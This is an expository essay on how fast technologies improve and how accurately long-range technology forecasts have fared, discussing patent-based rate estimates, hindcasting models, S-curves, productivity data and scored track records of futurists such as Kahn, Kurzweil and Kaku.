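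Comparing the Macintosh with the Pixel 10a gives a rough idea of how much more a buyer's money bought by 2026. The phone has about 65,000 times the memory at a fifth of the price, so each dollar buys about 330,000 times as much memory. Before adjusting for inflation, that is a gain of 35 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years, slightly slower than doubling every two years. However, an average between two dates doesn't show whether most of the gain came early. It also doesn't measure how fast the memory is, or how much useful work the phone does with it.

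### Is computing typical?

In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and technology, argues that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, has made people expect too much of everything else. Smil calculated rates of improvement for some of the things modern life depends on, and the last column below projects each rate over forty years.

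| Measure | Period | Improvement per year | Gain over forty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| American corn yields | since 1950 | 2.0% | 2.2-fold |
| Efficiency of steam turbines generating electricity | 20th century | 1.5% | 1.8-fold |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 2.6% | 2.8-fold |
| Fuel economy of new American cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% | 2.7-fold |
| Energy needed to make a ton of steel | 1950–2010 | 1.7% less | half as much |

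Smil concludes that energy, materials and transport technologies mostly improve by 1.5 to 3 percent a year. People probably rely on these technologies more than on faster phones to eat, keep warm and travel to work. But Smil chose his examples, just as people who argue from computing choose theirs. Several of his are efficiencies, which cannot grow quickly for long because they have a ceiling. For example, a turbine can never turn more than 100 percent of its heat into electricity.

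A fairer answer would come from a list of technologies that were not chosen to make a point. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, came close to this by starting with about five million American patents granted between 1976 and 2015. Each patent carries codes from two classification systems, one American and one international. Where an American code and an international code shared at least 100 patents, and more than chance would produce, the researchers treated those patents as one technology. This gave them 1,757 technologies, which cover 97 percent of the patents.

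Hardly any of these technologies have a measured record of performance, so the researchers had to estimate how fast each one improves. Patents cite earlier patents, and some sit on many of the chains of citations that lead from old inventions to new ones. Singh and colleagues gave every patent a score between 0 and 1 for how central it is in this sense, after allowing for its age and field. They then looked at 30 technologies with good performance records and found that those with more central patents had improved faster. The formula they fitted is

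k = C × e^(6.22X − 4.97)

where k is the yearly rate of improvement, X is the average centrality of the technology's patents, e is about 2.718 and C is a correction for having worked in logarithms. Raising X from 0.5 to 0.6 nearly doubles the estimated rate. In earlier work on the same 30 technologies, a closely related score had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rate. That is a strong relationship, but it leaves plenty of room for error about any single technology.

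The rate k is an exponent, so performance grows by a factor of e^k each year. The rate used for integrated chips is 36.5 percent, so their performance grows 1.44-fold a year and doubles about every 1.9 years.

| Technology | Estimated rate per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Candles | 2.8% | 25 years |
| Packaging and containers | 7.3% | 9.5 years |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 7.9 years |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5.2 years |
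| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% | 5.0 years |
| Integrated chips | 36.5% | 1.9 years |
| Network management software | 228.8% | under 4 months |

Only 201 of the 1,757 patented technologies, or about 11 percent, improve faster than chips, the usual example of fast improvement. Over 60 percent improve at less than 12.5 percent a year. The average is higher, at 19.2 percent, because a few very fast technologies raise it. The twenty fastest all involve software, while the slowest include hammocks, coat hangers and hair-removal devices.

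The estimates are still much higher than Smil's figures, and some are hard to believe. If the fuel economy of cars had improved at the estimated rate for engines, it would have risen from 13.5 miles per gallon in 1973 to more than 4,000 in 2014, but it reached only 37. Engines did improve in other ways, such as cleaner exhausts, and fuel economy depends on more than the engine. But Singh and colleagues say that different measures of the same technology improve at roughly the same rate, and fuel economy seems to be an exception. At the high end, the estimated rate for network management implies a tenfold improvement every year, in a field where hardly anyone has measured performance. The ranking of technologies is more believable than the rates, since chips, for example, do improve much faster than motors.

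### Testing forecasts on the past

A technology's past rate of improvement doesn't show how long the technology will keep improving. Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this with hindcasts in *How predictable is technological progress?*

The costs of three ways of making electricity have changed very differently. After inflation, the price of coal has gone up and down over 150 years without any lasting trend. Nuclear power became two or three times more expensive. The first practical solar cells appeared at about the same time as nuclear power, and the price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. A forecaster who continued each trend would have done quite well, but a sceptic would ask whether anyone could have known that beforehand, when coal might have become cheap and solar expensive.

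Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies. Most were chemicals, and the others included computer hardware, energy, household goods and a few foods. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen and dropped the rest, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity.

Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then each year

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

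where μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and n is a random shock. A drift of −0.10 means that costs fall by about 10 percent in an average year. The shocks have an average of zero and a typical size K, which measures how erratic the technology is. In this model shocks are permanent. If a new factory process makes solar panels 15 percent cheaper than expected, next year's fall starts from the new price. Fitting a straight line through the data would instead treat the cheap year as a temporary departure, with costs returning to the line afterwards.

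For most of the tests, the researchers estimated the drift from only five yearly changes and then forecast up to 20 years ahead. They made every forecast the data allowed, 6,391 in all. Their formula for how quickly the errors should grow fitted the actual errors well once they allowed for the tendency of one good year to follow another. Forecasts also improved when they used more years of past data. This supports trend extrapolation, because old data would have been useless or misleading if rates of improvement were constantly changing.

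At horizons beyond about 11 years, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast, though there are fewer technologies to test at that range. The true bias may be larger, because the researchers included only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen over their whole record. Somebody forecasting in 1970 would have had only the record up to then, and might have included a technology that was getting cheaper but stopped soon afterwards. Leaving out such technologies, which would have been forecast badly, makes trends look more dependable than they were.

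The tests also provide very little evidence about forty-year forecasts. A forty-year hindcast that starts from five yearly changes needs at least 46 years of data, and only one of the 53 series, the cost of American milk, is that long.

### How wide a forty-year forecast should be

The model still gives a useful minimum for how uncertain a forecaster should be. Suppose she has m yearly changes in cost and wants to forecast τ years ahead. She estimates the drift by averaging the changes, multiplies it by τ and adds the result to the logarithm of today's cost. Her forecast can be wrong for two reasons.

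1. New shocks will arrive. Each has variance K², variance being the square of the typical size. Independent variances add up, so τ years of shocks contribute τK².
2. Her estimate of the drift will be slightly off. The average of m independent changes has variance K²/m. She multiplies the estimate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², so this contributes τ²K²/m.

Future shocks are independent of the past ones that affected her estimate, so the total is

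K²τ + K²τ²/m = K²(τ + τ²/m).

Over short periods, new shocks cause most of the forecast error. Over long periods, error in the estimated drift causes most of it, because its contribution grows with the square of the forecast horizon, τ. The two contribute equally when τ equals m, the number of years of data, as in a forecast made forty years ahead from forty years of data.

If K = 0.2, costs typically stray about 20 percent from the expected change in a given year. For a forty-year forecast based on forty years of data, the variance is 0.04 × (40 + 40) = 3.2. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 1.79, so a 95 percent range extends 1.96 × 1.79, or 3.5, on each side of the forecast. These figures are in logarithms, so the true cost could be higher or lower than forecast by a factor of e^3.5, or about 33. With only ten years of data, the variance is 0.04 × (40 + 160) = 8, and the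 factor rises to about 256.

Farmer and Lafond's data show that shocks come in runs, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Such shocks cancel out less often than independent ones. To allow for this, they replaced the shock n with v + θv′, where v is this year's new shock, v′ is last year's and θ says how much of last year's shock carries over. A value of θ = 0.63 matched the errors in the hindcasts. The variance of the forecast then becomes

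K²A*/(1 + θ²), where A* = −2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m).

Setting θ to zero gives back the simple formula. The table applies both versions to a forecast forty years ahead with K = 0.2.

| Years of past data | 95% range if shocks are independent | 95% range with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256-fold either way | about 1,700-fold either way |
| 40 | 33-fold either way | about 120-fold either way |
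| Unlimited | 12-fold either way | about 30-fold either way |

Even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly would face the range in the bottom row. In practice she also has to estimate K from the same data, which widens the range further, especially if she has only ten years of data.

These ranges weaken the argument from past change less than they appear to. Technologies that improve quickly also tend to improve erratically, and in Farmer and Lafond's data a K of 0.2 usually goes with costs that fall by about 21 percent a year. Forty years of that would make the technology roughly 13,000 times cheaper. With forty years of data and the corrected range, the forecast runs from about 110 times cheaper to about 1.6 million times cheaper. That range is too wide for planning a factory, but even its low end is an enormous change. For a slow technology, the range is narrower and the predicted change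 is much smaller. The cost of electric cookers fell by about 2 percent a year in the same data, with a K of 0.04. By the simple formula, a cooker forty years later could cost anywhere from a fifth as much to slightly more than it did at the start.

All these calculations assume that the drift never changes. The formula allows for error in estimating the drift, but not for a change in the drift itself, such as a fall from 45 percent a year to 5. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts include some breaks of this kind, and the errors over 20 years still matched the model. Over forty years, however, a break is more likely and its effects have longer to accumulate. Nordhaus found that progress in computing sped up around 1945 and again around 1985. Smil gives an example of a slowdown. The speed of intercontinental travel rose by 5.6 percent a year from the ocean liners of 1900 to the Boeing 707 of 1958.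 At that rate, airliners would have reached about 8,000 kilometres an hour after another forty years, but they stayed at about 900.

### Kurzweil, Modis and the shape of the curve

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks that breaks of this second kind matter less than they seem. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, as *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains. But he says a new technology then takes over and builds on the last, so that progress as a whole forms "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the one before. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and extends it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge.

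The history of computing gives this theory some support. The machines in Nordhaus's record used gears, then relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors, and costs kept falling after 1945 as each technology replaced the last. But the timing fits less well. Nordhaus attributes the rapid gains of the three decades before 2006 to improvements in a single technology, the microprocessor, whose basic design dates from 1971. The steepest fall in costs in his record, from 1985 to 1995, therefore happened without a new technology taking over.

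It is also unclear what the law measures outside computing. One can count calculations per dollar, but there is no agreed unit for comparing a chemical structure, a brain and a phone. Anyone who draws such a curve has to choose which events to put on it. Fisher and Severini describe an earlier attempt by the historian Henry Adams, who began in 1904 with the doubling of coal extraction and proposed a general law of acceleration. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen.

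Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, has long disputed Kurzweil's law. He thinks that exponential growth is only ever the early part of an S-curve, and that this applies to the whole succession of technologies as well as to each one. The standard S-curve is the logistic,

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, r is the early rate of growth and t₀ is the time at which growth reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀ this is almost exactly an exponential. The shortfall is the same as the fraction of the ceiling already reached, so a technology at 3 percent of its ceiling is only 3 percent below the exponential it seems to be following.

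The table follows three invented technologies. All start at 1 and at first double about every two years, but they have different ceilings.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | about 512,000 | 999 |

After ten years the lowest figure is only 3 percent below the highest, while after forty years the gap is a thousandfold. Real data also contain shocks. With K = 0.2, ten years of independent shocks would typically move a technology up or down by a factor of nearly two, which would hide a 3 percent gap. Even after twenty years, when the technology with the low ceiling is at half the level of the exponential, an observer could reasonably attribute the gap to shocks. An observer could tell the two apart only after the forecast had lost most of its usefulness.

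Singh and colleagues favour exponential curves over S-curves. They argue that the levelling off in many well-known S-curves occurred only in particular components or companies, and that it disappears when researchers track the best performance of the whole technology over a long period. This is a good reason not to conclude that a technology has reached its limit whenever a single product stops improving, although airliner speeds did level off across the whole technology.

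Sometimes a forecaster knows that a trend has a ceiling but not where it is. The share of people who use the internet can't go above 100 percent, so it was bound to follow something like an S-curve. Modis forecast that it would level off near 72 percent, but in the United States it passed 90 percent. Kurzweil's side can make the opposite mistake and assume that a ceiling is always far away because nobody has reached it yet.

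Physical limits, such as those on turbines and transistors, are usually a better guide to how far a trend will continue than the shape of its early curve. But an engineer can't use them to predict what will replace the transistor, and Kurzweil may still turn out to be right about that.

### A million-fold gain and everyday life

Even if chips improved a million-fold in forty years, people's lives did not obviously become twice as good. The usual measure of how technology affects the economy is labour productivity, the value of what people produce in an hour of work. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon found that it grew by about 2.8 percent a year in the United States from 1920 to 1970, but only about 1.6 percent a year from 1970 to 2014, the decades of the microprocessor. At the later rate, productivity grows about 1.9-fold in forty years.

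Gordon's explanation is that the earlier inventions changed more of life. Electricity, running water and the car affected how people cooked, washed, travelled and stayed healthy, while computers mostly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information. Kay made a similar point in the late 1990s in *The future is not what it used to be*, by imagining someone who lived from 1860 to 1960. That person would have seen cars and aeroplanes replace horses and electricity arrive at home. They might also have lived to 1960 only because people no longer caught smallpox or drank contaminated water. By comparison, he wrote, "internet shopping seems a rather minor novelty." Kay was writing before smartphones, which might have made him less dismissive, but they too would have to be compared with advances such as clean water.

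Defenders of computing reply that output statistics miss improvements in quality. If a new computer costs the same as last year's but is twice as fast, statisticians must decide how much of the improvement to count as extra output, and they may count too little. Nordhaus's results support this. He found that the price of computing power fell by 57.5 percent a year between 1990 and 2002, using logarithmic rates, while the official index for personal computers fell by 28.6 percent a year over a similar period. Part of the gap is not a measurement error, because the prices of the case, disk drives and other parts did not fall nearly as fast as the processor's. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell contained a $218 processor. Official statistics also have trouble counting things that people no longer pay for. When people take photographs on their phones, the money they used to spend on film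 disappears from output, although they may take far more pictures.

Kay grants that statisticians probably undervalue better quality, but he points out that this can explain the slowdown only if they undervalue it by much more than they used to. Earlier figures also missed a lot. For instance, it would have been hard to capture the value of not dying of an infection in a price index for medicine. The slowdown in Gordon's figures would disappear only if the statistics had missed an extra 1.2 percentage points of growth every year from 1970 to 2014. True output per hour would then have been about two-thirds higher in 2014 than the official figure.

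Errors in measuring computers alone are unlikely to be that large. Suppose computers make up 1 percent of economic output and the official index understates their improvement by 30 percentage points a year. Measured total growth would then be too low by 0.3 points a year, a quarter of what the defender needs. Free software, online maps and video calls would add something, but there is no agreed way to value them. The reply therefore weakens Gordon's case but does not refute it.

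Nordhaus gives two further reasons why such a large gain had such a modest effect. First, computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1 percent of the value of America's capital in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000, so even very rapid progress in them was confined to a small part of the economy. Second, as calculation became cheaper, people used it for less valuable things. When clerks did the calculations, firms reserved them for work like payroll and insurance tables, whereas a phone can now use billions of calculations to add a visual effect to a selfie.

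## How old long-range forecasts have scored

A hindcast tests a formula on a technology that already has a price, but many startling forecasts are about things nobody has built yet, such as the housework robot. The way to test people's skill at those is to check old forecasts against what happened. Several researchers have done this for forecasts reaching ten to thirty-odd years ahead. The share they found to be right ranges from 3 to 76 percent, and a good part of that spread comes from how they chose and graded the forecasts.

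### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute and made Kahn the leading futurist of his day. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

After the century ended, Richard Albright asked eight people with experience in a range of scientific fields to judge the forecasts on the list. According to Luke Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), each judge independently rated every forecast from 1 to 5. The ratings were 1 for "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), 2 for "Okay" (a good prediction that had come true), 3 for "Not Yet", 4 for "Oops", and 5 for "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

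A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This rule is fairly strict, because if seven judges said "Okay" and the eighth said "Not Yet", the average would be 17/8, or 2.125, and the forecast would fail. About 45 percent passed. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes, and a wide range of uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

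In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) also sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50 percent in every other field. He attributes the difference to the fact that computing and communication equipment was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

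This is awkward for anyone who argues by analogy from computing, because Kahn and Wiener's forecasts did best in that field. A reader in 2000 who checked only the computing entries would have thought them superb forecasters, and might have trusted their forecast of hibernation too. The list also weakens the claim that nobody forty years ago could have pictured today's machines. As early as 1967, Kahn and Wiener expected cheap, fast connections to ordinary homes, perhaps through "light pipes", though they did not describe a Pixel.

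The computing forecasts may have been easier, though. Large firms already owned computers in 1967, so widespread business use was a fairly small change, whereas nobody had put a person into hibernation even briefly. Albright's percentages are not adjusted for this difference in difficulty.

Kay draws a similar contrast from the same period. He writes that someone who in 1966 had projected the past pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. People still do not mine the oceans or live in undersea colonies. Automated grocery shops were feasible when he was writing, but customers did not want them. Like Smil, Kay suspects that people misjudge the pace of everything else because of electronics.

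Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers the charitable reading that they meant only that most of the innovations had a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90 percent. But straight after the hundred, they listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", meaning probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. Each of the hundred should therefore have had a better than 83 percent chance, and at least 83 or so should have arrived. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but this is a weak excuse because they called the hundred innovations very likely.

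The futurist Andy Hines, who runs a graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, later scored the same hundred forecasts by himself. He judged that 49 percent of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000, similar to the panel's result, and that another 25 percent had come close. Counting the near misses as correct would have raised his figure to 74 percent.

### From 14 percent to 76 percent

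Fye and colleagues got a much lower figure when they scored technology forecasts in a 2013 study. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38 to 39 percent of its forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of the longer-range ones did. Each forecast named a year and succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of that year. A ten-year forecast could therefore be off by up to three years and still succeed.

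Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, scored forecasts of twenty to thirty years at 76 percent. They took 81 statements about ground warfare, nearly all for 2020, from five sources written between 1991 and 2000. The sources were a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, the findings of an army project and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists rated the statements, each sticking to subjects they knew, on a scale from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti mostly went with the prevailing view and gave more weight to those who knew the field best.

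The judges counted a technology as available if someone in any technologically developed country had tested a complete working system, put one on sale or used one, even experimentally. The rule did not require an army to have adopted it. Kott and Perconti chose it because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment, and they wanted to score forecasts of technology without also scoring forecasts of wars.

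Suppose that in 1990 someone forecast robot scout vehicles for 2020, and an army first tried one in 2008. Kott and Perconti would mark the forecast right because 2008 is before 2020. Under the 30 percent rule, the event had to fall between 2011 and 2029, so the forecast would fail for being too cautious. If instead a company built a single robot scout in 2019 and nobody bought it, Kott and Perconti would still mark the forecast right, but it would count as wrong in a study that measured adoption.

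*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) contains the largest collection of old long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, selected 17 documents, partly for their analytical rigour. One contained only other people's forecasts. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from the other 16 and was able to check 435 of them. Under the 30 percent rule, 152 of those 435 succeeded, or 35 percent.

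| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | Eight judges gave an average of "Okay" or better | about 45% |
| Hines | The same 100 | One judge thought it had clearly occurred by 2000 | 49% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, over ten years ahead | It happened within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 on many subjects, at least ten years ahead | The same, or within the forecast's own range of dates | 35% |
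| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | A working version existed, with partial credit | 76% |

The marking rule probably accounts for much of the gap between the bottom row and the two above it. It can't explain why Mullins found more than twice the success rate of Fye and colleagues, since both studies used the 30 percent rule. The choice of documents is a likelier reason for that difference. Among Mullins's larger sources, success ranged from 16 percent for a 1964 report by the RAND research institute to 68 percent for NASA's *Outlook for Space*. A sample with more documents like RAND's and fewer like NASA's would have had results a lot like the earlier study's. Mullins also covered a wider range of subjects, but that doesn't explain the difference, because even among the technology forecasts 37 percent succeeded.

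Mullins also found that the success rate hardly changed as forecasts reached further ahead. It was 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at eleven to twenty and 36 percent beyond that. But the 30 percent rule allows an error of three years either way on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so a steady success rate means that the typical error grew with the length of the forecast.

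Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, and forecasts based on expert opinion only 16 percent. This fits Albright's view that forecasters do well when they have a trend to extend. However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from the RAND report, and the numerical trends came from just three documents, one of which projected city populations. RAND's experts may therefore have scored lower mainly because they took on harder questions.

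For comparison, Mullins calculated that someone picking dates at random would succeed 21 percent of the time. Trends, models and scenarios scored well above that, but experts scored 17 percent with a few extreme cases removed. The study concludes that every method beat random guessing, which is wrong for the experts. Its statistical test checked whether each method was clearly worse than guessing, and the study counted the experts as better because they were not clearly worse.

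Kott and Perconti's more useful result is that the 38 statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems scored 0.87 on average, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles scored 0.65. They calculated that a gap this large was unlikely to arise by chance. The result agrees with Albright's, although the forecasters, judges and decade were different. Part of the gap was unavoidable, because some of the weapons forecasts contradicted each other. For example, one source said there would be no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while two others expected a combat aircraft to carry a laser that could destroy another aircraft. The nine statements on direct-fire weapons scored 50 percent, and could hardly have scored above 78 percent because they included two such contradictory pairs.

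Kott and Perconti also found that 89 percent of the statements pointed to an area where research had advanced and people were still investing. That standard would count forecasts of fusion power made since the 1950s as successful, even though fusion does not yet supply commercial power.

Their stronger criticism of the field is that such studies do not count technologies that nobody forecast, so a forecaster could score 100 percent with a list that left out the World Wide Web. This omission matters a great deal for the argument from past change, which is that people failed to imagine what was coming.

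### Kurzweil's 86 percent and Luu's 7 percent

Ray Kurzweil, who proposed the law of accelerating returns, has claimed that 86 percent of his predictions were accurate. In the breakdown quoted by Dan Luu, who writes about computing, 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. An article repeating the claim cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu marked the predictions on that list and found 4 of 59 right, or 7 percent.

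The two figures come from lists of different lengths, so selection could explain some of the gap. But if all 59 predictions were among the 147, Luu's marking would allow at most 92 correct predictions, or 63 percent, even if the other 88 had all come true. Unless the two lists share few predictions, the markers must also have disagreed about what counts as correct.

Luu takes predictions literally, including their dates. Kurzweil expected a voice-operated typewriter by 1985, and Luu marks this wrong because speech recognition became usable, with a lot of correcting, only around 2013. Kurzweil also expected telephones that translated between languages by the early 2000s. Phones can now translate conversations, so he was wrong only about the date. The date would matter to an investor who put money into voice typewriters in 1982, but someone who only wanted to know whether machines would one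 day take dictation would have learned something true from Kurzweil. An error of five years hardly matters in a forecast about the next forty years, but an error of 28 years, like the one for the typewriter, does.

The predictions also differed in difficulty. According to Luu, the ones Kurzweil got right tended to be dull, such as that there would be no giant economic collapse, or that cochlear implants, which were already spreading, would be in wide use by 2019. His bolder predictions did badly. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year, which would in effect let people escape old age. Luu puts the actual rise at the time at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, so Kurzweil had rounded the rate up before assuming that it would accelerate.

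Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, many of them readers of the discussion forum LessWrong, also rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of Open Philanthropy, read the results as showing that 12 percent were true, and called Kurzweil's record something between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objects that 12 percent is a share of all the ratings. The volunteers skipped predictions as they chose, so some predictions got more ratings and counted for more. When he averages the ratings for each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 round to "true".

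Luu's method is better, but Kurzweil's admirers can also cite the same averages. Only 32 of the predictions round to "false", and another 70 fall between "true" and "false". The ratings can therefore be accurately summarized as 3 percent true or as fewer than a third false.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree about futurists in general as well. Karnofsky commissioned Arb Research to find and score predictions in the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. About half of Asimov's and Clarke's long-range predictions came true, and about 35 percent of Heinlein's. Karnofsky thought this was fine for people who had put little effort into forecasting. Luu chose futurists from Wikipedia's list and judged them much more harshly. He found that 3 percent of the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions in roughly the first half of a 1997 book were correct,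 and 10 percent of those by Patrick Dixon, who writes about business trends.

Karnofsky wanted reasonably thoughtful writers who were famous for something other than accurate predictions, whereas Luu's futurists were famous for their predictions, and bold predictions probably sell more books than careful ones.

Karnofsky and Luu also treated near misses differently. Arb sorted predictions into right, wrong, and a middle group that was ambiguous or nearly right. Karnofsky left out the whole middle group, whereas Luu left out only the ambiguous predictions and marked the near misses wrong. For a writer with 40 right predictions, 40 wrong ones and 20 near misses, Karnofsky's method gives 40 out of 80, or 50 percent, and Luu's gives 40 out of 100, or 40 percent. The difference is modest, and Luu accepts that the three novelists would still score well above his futurists.

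Luu also disputes some of Arb's individual marks. One passage that Arb marked "unambiguously right" said the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu would not mark it at all, because a statement that something may well happen cannot turn out to be false. Another passage was a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport by making the results predictable. A third said the effects of waste and pollution would become more apparent. Luu is surely right about the questions, since a question doesn't predict anything. The pollution forecast is a harder case because it could have been wrong, even if few people would have bet against it. A marker who excludes easy forecasts will give a lower score.

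A forecaster's accuracy means little unless we also know how difficult the predictions were. Luu reports that the economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 bets out of 23, mainly by betting against other people's rash claims. This is a better record than any futurist's, but Luu points out that someone using this method could never forecast a big change until it was nearly certain. Arb graded predictions by difficulty, from those that were already common knowledge to those with no trend behind them. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were as safe as saying that nobody would travel through time.

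Luu thinks good forecasters know their subject deeply, while bad ones apply one big idea to everything. One of his good examples is Steve Yegge, a programmer who got about half of nine predictions right. But Luu admits he chose his good forecasters from memory because they had good records, so the examples fit his theory but don't test it. Yegge was also mostly looking only five to ten years ahead.

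Dixon's 1998 book better illustrates what a trend leaves out. He saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that by 2005 people would have many of them at home. He was roughly right about the price. But mobile phones were spreading at the same time, and he had even predicted that they would spread quickly. A household where everyone carries a mobile phone has little use for several landlines.

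Pessimists seem to have done no better than optimists, though Luu looked at them only briefly. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. When this did not happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

### Muehlhauser's objections

Muehlhauser reviewed the track record of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy in 2019. His main finding was that it is hard to learn much from that record, including from Mullins's study, which he had commissioned.

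Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate a forecast has to be to count as reliable. Another from that year was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet could make that true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. By contrast, anyone with the official statistics can check a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000.

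Even a precise forecast can pass one test and fail another. In 1972 someone predicted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level that year was about 370, so the forecast was slightly too high. But the level reached 380 roughly five years later, and the forecast would comfortably pass the 30 percent rule, which allows a 28-year forecast to be more than eight years out.

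Sometimes a clear forecast is hard to score because the facts are unclear. A 1980 report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Mullins's team had to do some guesswork to score it, because the available sources gave figures for other years and people disagree about where a city ends.

Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50 percent sure of each, but badly overconfident if they were 90 percent sure. Kahn and Wiener are unusual because they left enough clues for Muehlhauser to estimate roughly how confident they were.

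The most serious gap is the lack of a baseline, the score someone could have got without any skill. Anyone can score well by predicting that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. Kott and Perconti mention a study of mental health care in which forecasters in 1981 said that nine developments would happen within thirty years and nine would not. They got 13 of the 18 right, or 72 percent, compared with Kott and Perconti's own 76 percent. Because these were yes-or-no questions, someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty. Nobody can do even this calculation for most collections of forecasts. Muehlhauser does not find Mullins's 21 percent baseline convincing.

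He also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises went back to check the results. Kahn and Wiener had little to gain in 1967 from being right about the year 2000, but a dull book would have lost them readers immediately.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in a long-running study of expert political forecasts. He wrote questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget over the next ten years. Random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time, which gave him a proper baseline. He set some questions as far as 25 years ahead, such as whether a particular state would deploy a nuclear or biological weapon.

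When Tetlock published his main results in 2005, hardly any of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones had. His "long-term" forecasts mostly covered three to five years. People often cite the study as showing that expert accuracy falls to the level of chance after five years. Muehlhauser checked and found that accuracy had fallen towards chance, but by less than he had assumed from the claim. Tetlock and colleagues published further evidence on the longer forecasts in 2023. All of these questions concerned politics and economics, so the results are a better guide to how well experts foresee events such as border changes than to how well they foresee new technology.

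These objections weaken the overall percentages most. A comparison between fields is more reliable when the same judges have applied the same rule to both, as Albright's panel did, because a harsh or lenient rule affects both fields. The comparison would still be misleading if one field's forecasts were vaguer or easier, and nobody has ruled that out for computing.

### Amara's saying

People often respond to forecasters' poor record by citing a saying attributed to the American futurist Roy Amara, that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If this is right, old long-range forecasts should generally have predicted too little change, which would support the argument from past change.

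Mullins's data allow a partial test of Amara's saying, which implies that in the longest-range forecasts, most of the forecast dates should have been too late. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, 236 were about events that had happened by the time of the study. These events came before the forecast date about as often as after it, and this did not change with the range of the forecast.

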